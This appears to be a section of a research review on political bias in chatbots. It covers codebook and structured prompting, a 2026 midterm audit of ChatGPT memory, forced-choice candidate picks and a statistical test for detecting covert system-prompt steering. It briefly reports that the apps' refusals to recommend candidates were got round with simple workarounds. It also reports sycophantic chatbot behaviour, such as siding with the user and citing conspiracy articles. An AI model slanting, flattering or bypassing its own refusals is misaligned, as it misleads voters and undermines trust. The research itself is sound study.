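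$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Human annotators usually work from a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts, on tasks unrelated to politics. In one task, the model judged how many steps of strategic reasoning lay behind a player's message. GPT 5.4 agreed with the human label 47.4% of the time with one-line instructions and 81.3% with the full codebook text. With the codebook's examples added, agreement was between 82% and 88% on the three tasks.

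The gain came from the information in the codebook, and its presentation hardly mattered. When the prompt included the full text, changing the layout made no significant difference to GPT 5.4's scores, and naming the type of experiment added at most a few points. Asking the model to reason longer didn't help either. With the one-line instructions, reasoning lowered accuracy on the strategy task by 11.5 points, presumably because the model had misunderstood the categories it was reasoning about. These scores somewhat overstate accuracy, because Çelebi and Penczynski kept only messages on which two people had agreed.

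Results for political texts are mixed. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues wrote codebooks with the help of a political scientist and gave them to three small open-weight models. The codebooks helped the models recognise hyperpartisan news articles, with F1 reaching 0.81. But they generally made all three models worse at sorting news into left, centre and right.

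The failure on political leaning has two plausible explanations. The models may have been too small, since Maggini and colleagues tested only small ones and Çelebi and Penczynski found that extra detail could hurt smaller models. Political categories are also harder to define, because the positions that count as "left" shift, while the meaning of a promise is the same in most settings. Giving the same political codebook to a much larger model would help show which explanation matters more. For now, training works better than prompting. Llama 3.1 8B averaged an F1 of about 0.42 on political leaning from instructions alone and 0.79 after training on labelled news.

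### Step-by-step prompts

Maggini and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the models to consider sentiment, rhetoric, framing and ideology before choosing a label. These prompts mostly did worse than simpler ones, though they did clearly better on one fake news dataset.

Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, used step-by-step prompts to detect evasion in interviews with American presidents. A model assigned each reply to one of nine categories, such as an explicit answer, a deflection to another topic or a dodge. The more structured prompt arranged the categories in a hierarchy and included nine examples. The plainer prompt listed the categories without examples but still asked for reasoning before the label.

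Grok 4 Fast in reasoning mode had an average F1 over the nine categories of 0.5147 with the structured prompt and 0.5126 with the plain one. That difference is far too small to matter on 308 replies. Turning on reasoning mode made a much larger difference than arranging the categories did.

The best system was cautious about calling anything a dodge. When it did so it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 19% of the real dodges, which gives

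$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.83\times0.19}{0.83+0.19}\approx0.3$$

It often classed the rest as implicit answers, generalities or deflections. Tran and Dinh suspect that reasoning step by step leads models to find a specific meaning in vague political language. That would be a drawback of structured prompts, since a model told to analyze every reply will do so even when the reply has no substance. Tran and Dinh also suggest that the hierarchy produces clearer reasoning, but they scored only the final labels, so their results don't show whether the reasoning matched the labels more closely.

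### Steadier labels of unsatisfactory quality

A Lithuanian study is the clearest case of prompt structure making answers more consistent but still not good enough. For *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques*, Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 online comments, more than nine in ten of them about political news. Four experts marked the passages that used any of 14 techniques, such as scapegoating or name-calling. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 four kinds of prompt, each more detailed than the last.

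The first prompt didn't name the techniques, and the model made up very many labels, including "Sowing Doubt and Distrust" and "Encouraging Doubt and Distrust" for the same thing. Listing the 14 techniques in the second prompt cut the number of different labels by 97%. This large gain in consistency was almost automatic, because a model given a list of names will mostly use them.

The model flagged nearly the same comments as manipulative each time, but it flagged around nine in ten of them, so its choices could not vary much between runs. The passages it picked out were less stable. Even at temperature zero, a single run missed between 21% and 38% of the distinct passages found across five identical runs.

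Each of the most detailed prompts covered one technique and included a definition, conditions a passage had to meet, and an instruction to check the answer. These prompts did best overall, with a mean F1 of 0.485. Most of the slogans GPT-4.1 reported did not overlap with anything the experts had marked. Four other models, including GPT-5.4, scored between 0.235 and 0.418 with the same prompts. Butkienė and colleagues conclude that the output is not good enough even as a first draft for human annotators to correct. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which addition helped. The experts' agreement with one another was also only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59).

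Butkienė and colleagues point out that a prompt can produce the same wrong output every time. In political work, the errors may also favour one side. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models were uneven at detecting extreme political bias in news, and that a model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its classification errors. A model that always overlooked one side's most extreme articles would get a perfect score for consistency, and its answers on the Political Compass Test might not reveal the problem.

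### Stating principles before deciding

A study of software decisions suggests a more promising kind of structure. Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, gave six inexpensive models pairs of dilemmas with the same underlying logic. One version in each pair also contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that one option had worked well before. The researchers measured how often the cue changed the model's choice:

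| Addition to the prompt | Choices changed by the cue |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Warning about bias, plus "You are an unbiased software engineer" | 8.3% |
| Both of these, plus an instruction to state relevant best practices first | 6.3% |

Telling the model to reason gave it no standard to reason from, and it may have built its reasoning around the cue. Stating best practices gave it a standard that didn't depend on the cue, but framing still changed about 15% of choices. When the dilemma included the outcome of a decision, asking for best practices could make the results worse, perhaps because the model chose practices that justified the known outcome.

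The method would be easy to try on political questions because the design closely resembles a comparison between neutral and loaded ones. But voters disagree about which principles should decide a political question, whereas engineers broadly agree on many best practices, such as testing code. Before saying whether immigrants without legal status should be able to apply for citizenship, a model could cite respect for the law, fairness to people who applied through legal channels, keeping families together or the needs of employers. Its answer will depend heavily on which of these it states first. A loaded question might also influence that choice, much as a known outcome seems to have influenced the choice of best practices.

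### How structure can fix one frame

A structured prompt can make political answers more consistent by limiting what the model considers. Suppose a model supports citizenship in half of its answers to various wordings of a bare question, so that 50% of answer pairs disagree. A developer adds the instruction "First consider wages, public spending and border enforcement", and support falls to 10% under every wording. Only 18% of pairs now disagree, so the model appears much more robust to paraphrasing.

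Another developer writes "First consider families, tax revenue and labour shortages", and support rises to 90%. Again only 18% of pairs disagree. But if each answer from the first prompt is paired with each answer from the second, 82% of the pairs disagree. Using the same measure of disagreement as before:

$$\text{effect of the structure}=D_{\text{between structures}}-D_{\text{within structures}}=82-18=64\text{ points}$$

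The answer depends on the developer's list of considerations. Users would usually have no way of knowing this, and each developer would still report that the model is robust.

Haller and colleagues similarly found that examples with random answers often made a model's answers about as consistent as examples with politicians' answers did, but the resulting bias could differ substantially. For Llama 405B on the free market, the bias changed sign. The last of the 60 examples also strongly influenced the result. A researcher who tried only one set of examples could mistake their effect for a stable property of the model.

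A test that could reveal a fixed frame would combine several reasonable structures with several neutral wordings of each question, and repeat every combination to measure the noise floor. It would also need a version with relevant new information, such as the conditions in a citizenship bill, because a structure that makes a model ignore the wording may make it ignore the facts as well. The possible results have different meanings:

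| Across wordings | Across structures | With relevant new information | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stance | Same stance | Stance responds | The answer is coherent and uses the context. |
| Same stance | Different stances | Either | The structure has fixed a frame. |
| Same stance | Same stance | Stance never responds | The model is rigid. |
| Different stances | Either | Either | The structures have not solved the original problem. |

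None of these studies ran the whole test on political stances. The test would be fairly small, since five structures, five wordings and ten repeats come to 250 answers per question, and the version with new information would add another 250. Choosing the structures is harder. If one person writes all five, the structures may all leave out the same considerations, and the model will look coherent because of that omission. People on each side of the issue should therefore write some of them.

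## Audits of chatbots as people use them

Nearly all the experiments so far reached the models through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts directly. This gives researchers control over the prompt but leaves out much of what a chatbot's users get. ChatGPT adds OpenAI's instructions, can search the web and may draw on a user's earlier conversations. Two studies from the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026 seem at first to conflict. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote when it was used through people's own ChatGPT accounts, but an OpenAI model reached through the API picked the Democrat in 97% of its choices.

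### Four answers to each question

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by researchers at Princeton University. Between 31 October and 3 November they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants completed a survey about their party, ideology and voting intention, and the researchers never passed the answers to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions from each participant's own account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if you care most about the cost of living.

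The audit asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers together in random order, with no label showing which ones used memory.

The repeats measure how much ChatGPT's answers ordinarily vary, so that this variation isn't mistaken for an effect of memory. The researchers took the average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer and subtracted the average gap between two memory-off answers. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

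That figure does not show which way answers moved, and it would also rise if memory only made answers more erratic. The researchers therefore measured direction separately. Turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations (about 0.08 points) towards the participant's own party. The evidence for this shift is weaker (p < 0.05).

An average of 0.08 points could come from a small shift in every answer or from large changes to a few. The average would be about the same if one answer in 36 moved by three points and the others didn't change. A few large changes seem more likely, because when answers already vary, a small uniform shift widens some gaps and narrows others, so it would hardly have affected the 0.12.

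In one of the two published examples, the rating changed by exactly that amount. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. In the other example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory moved that answer towards the user's party and also made it more balanced. A gap between answers is therefore not enough to support the project's summary that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant".

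The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came from the half of the answers given with memory on, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if memory made no difference. The slant seems to come from what answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Memory made the most difference on questions about the news.

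The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The memory-off answers are also an imperfect baseline, because a model can often still access the user's name, approximate location and usage data. Any tailoring based on those would appear in all four answers, so the comparison would not reveal it. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that members of an MIT team studying the same problem told Hsu it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy.

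### Models ordered to name a candidate

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran a much blunter test on 21 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Convovo asked whom to vote for in a particular race, demanded one name and added "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." It sent this prompt through APIs, with web search on, to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and to Grok 4.7 from SpaceX's AI division.

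The main sample was 479 races for Congress and state governor, with three answers per race from each model. These counts follow from the study's published data, as reported by 林承志 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*:

| Model | Democrat | Republican | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,082 | 29 | 13 | 313 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86 | 952 | 24 | 375 |

When they chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. As shares of all answers, including refusals and choices of other candidates, these figures fall to 75% and 66%. Local politics had little effect on GPT's choices. It picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

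OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is designed to be objective by default" and declines to tell users whom to vote for. It said the study had used a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation and had tested a developer API, which doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. SpaceX's AI division did not respond to TechCrunch in time.

### Forced choice and product settings

A forced choice measures how consistently a model favors one side, but not how strongly. A model that rated the Democrat very slightly higher in every race could pick the Democrat every time, even if its open answers about the same races might look almost neutral. GPT's preference may be stronger than that, but the 97% figure can't establish it. Forced-choice prompts are also far from how people really use chatbots. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* makes this criticism of an earlier paper.

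Convovo also put the question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, and both refused, so something in the products, as well as the wording of the prompt, affects whether they recommend candidates. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI told The Free Press that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users explicitly asked. Such an instruction would also help explain why the Princeton researchers found so few recommendations. Other products may give them more readily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter whom Claude advised to support Karen Bass, the incumbent, over a city council member.

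OpenAI is right that the API result doesn't describe what ChatGPT users normally see. But an app that refuses to name a candidate may still run on a model with a preference. Parikh later got the apps to answer with simple workarounds, and their recommendations largely matched the API results. He argues that the lean could matter in less direct conversations, such as when someone asks which candidate has the better position on an issue. The Princeton audit included questions close to that, but it measured how much memory changes an answer, so it would not detect a slant present in all four answers.

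Research outside politics also suggests that results from an API may not hold for chatbots. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chatbots. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to API requests brought consistency close to the chatbots' level but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. The companies may run slightly different models in the two places, which could explain part of that gap, but outsiders can't check this.

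### What web search contributed

The models in Convovo's test chose their own searches, which differed along partisan lines. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

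At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 races with search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. 林承志 reports that in the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, while GPT did so in 43.

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for. The claim about GPT is well supported, since its lean persisted without any search results. The claim about Grok is less certain. The new prompt supplied names as well as removing search, so either change could have caused the refusals, and a model that refuses may still have a lean. Grok's choice of search terms could come from the model or from hidden instructions, since every Grok request carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't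 see.

### Why the shifts are smaller in people's own accounts

In POLI-SHIFT, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 15% to 37% of the width of the scale, depending on the model. If memory shifts answers equally far in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, the gap in the Princeton audit is twice 0.08 points, or about 3% of a scale six points wide. The comparison is crude because one scale measures agreement with a policy and the other measures the slant of a text, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain why the gap in POLI-SHIFT is at least five times as large.

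Weaker cues are the best-supported explanation. In the laboratory the prompt states the user's politics outright, as when Törnberg and Schimmel's asker announced being a conservative Republican. A real user's memory may hold a job, a diet and a half-finished coding project. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* tested how much the strength of the cue matters by changing one sentence of memory and nothing else. Three GPT and three Claude models answered five questions about the midterms, ten times per condition, using the same ten search results each time. The outcome was which articles they cited first:

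| Sentence in memory | Change in the first three citations |
|---|---|
| The user likes a named publisher | That publisher appeared 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| The user is a Republican | 0.125 to the right |
| The user is a Democrat | 0.035 to the left, not significant |
| The user is a professor or an estate agent | No significant change |
| The user keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

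The political scores run from −1 (all left-leaning publishers) to +1 (all right-leaning ones). A shift of 0.125 equals replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. American professors are mostly Democrats and estate agents lean Republican, but neither hint had a detectable effect on the models. If most real memories contain only hints like these, we would expect small average shifts and the lack of any substantial change in ChatGPT's sources.

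Some users will have given much stronger cues, however. Another sentence in the experiment described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that in memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The GPT models never cited such an article. Even without endorsing an article, citing it puts it in front of someone inclined to believe it.

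Open-ended answers are a less convincing explanation. They let ChatGPT respond without reaching a verdict, whereas most laboratory tests require one. But Fu and colleagues also used open-ended answers and found large shifts, although their prompts told models to write for the user described.

The instructions in a chatbot product might also reduce the shifts, but products aren't always less sycophantic than APIs. In one test, Wang and colleagues presented each personal dispute twice, with the moral positions reversed, and counted how often a model took the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percentage points more often in the chatbot than through the API, and one version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19 points more often.

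The Princeton voting questions may also have left little for memory to add, because they stated the user's top priority whether memory was on or off. A user who says they worry about protecting democracy, for example, has already given ChatGPT a hint about their politics.

Adding known memories to new accounts would help separate these explanations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) did this on a small scale, with two political personas in separate ChatGPT accounts and a third account with memory off. A larger study could state the user's party in some accounts' memories and only an occupation in others, then run the Princeton questions several times in each account. If stating the party shifted answers as much as it did in the laboratory, weak cues would be the main reason for the gap.

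### Detecting a changed system prompt from outside

A company could use the system prompt to change a chatbot's political answers without telling users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in July that new instructions for Grok to assume some media information was biased had led users to complain of a rightward tilt. One user received an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Such complaints are an unreliable way to detect changes to the system prompt, because people notice striking answers and can't easily tell whether a new instruction or ordinary variation caused them.

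Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose a statistical test for detecting changes in a chatbot's answers. A monitor writes a few open questions on a sensitive topic, asks each one many times and stores the answers. Later the monitor asks the same questions again, converts both batches of answers into embeddings and calculates the cosine similarity between the two batches' average embeddings. This similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance that Cen and colleagues used. To estimate the noise floor, or how far the similarity would fall by chance, the test pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the similarity, repeating this many times. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give a similarity as low as the real one, the p-value is 0.012 and the monitor flags a change.

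Kröger and Barkett simulated steering by comparing answers under neutral and biased system prompts. Some biased prompts gave the model a religious outlook, while others gave it a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it to let that belief guide its answers without mentioning it. They also tried Grok 4's long, published system prompt, with and without an added conservative Christian worldview. Across all experiments, the test flagged 444 of the 454 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and 5 of the 196 in which it hadn't.

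Those results are good, but the changes were fairly heavy-handed because the prompts told models to adopt a worldview. A milder instruction about which sources to trust might be harder to detect. The test also can't distinguish political steering from other changes. Earlier work on the method found that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. In a real chatbot, a model update, new search results, or an unexplained jump like the one in Cen and colleagues' election data could also trigger it. Anyone using the test to monitor a chatbot would at least need to keep memory off and use the same account settings throughout.

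Repeated testing adds false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a monitor that ran one independent test a week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changed. A stricter threshold reduces that chance but makes small changes easier to miss.

An alarm therefore needs follow-up. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the flagged answers with political parties' positions, which would help show whether the change had a political direction. Another check would be to grade answers to matched requests from both political sides, before and after the alarm. Neither step would reveal who made the change or why. The monitor also needs answers from before the steering began, so a chatbot whose system prompt was slanted from the first day could pass every later test.
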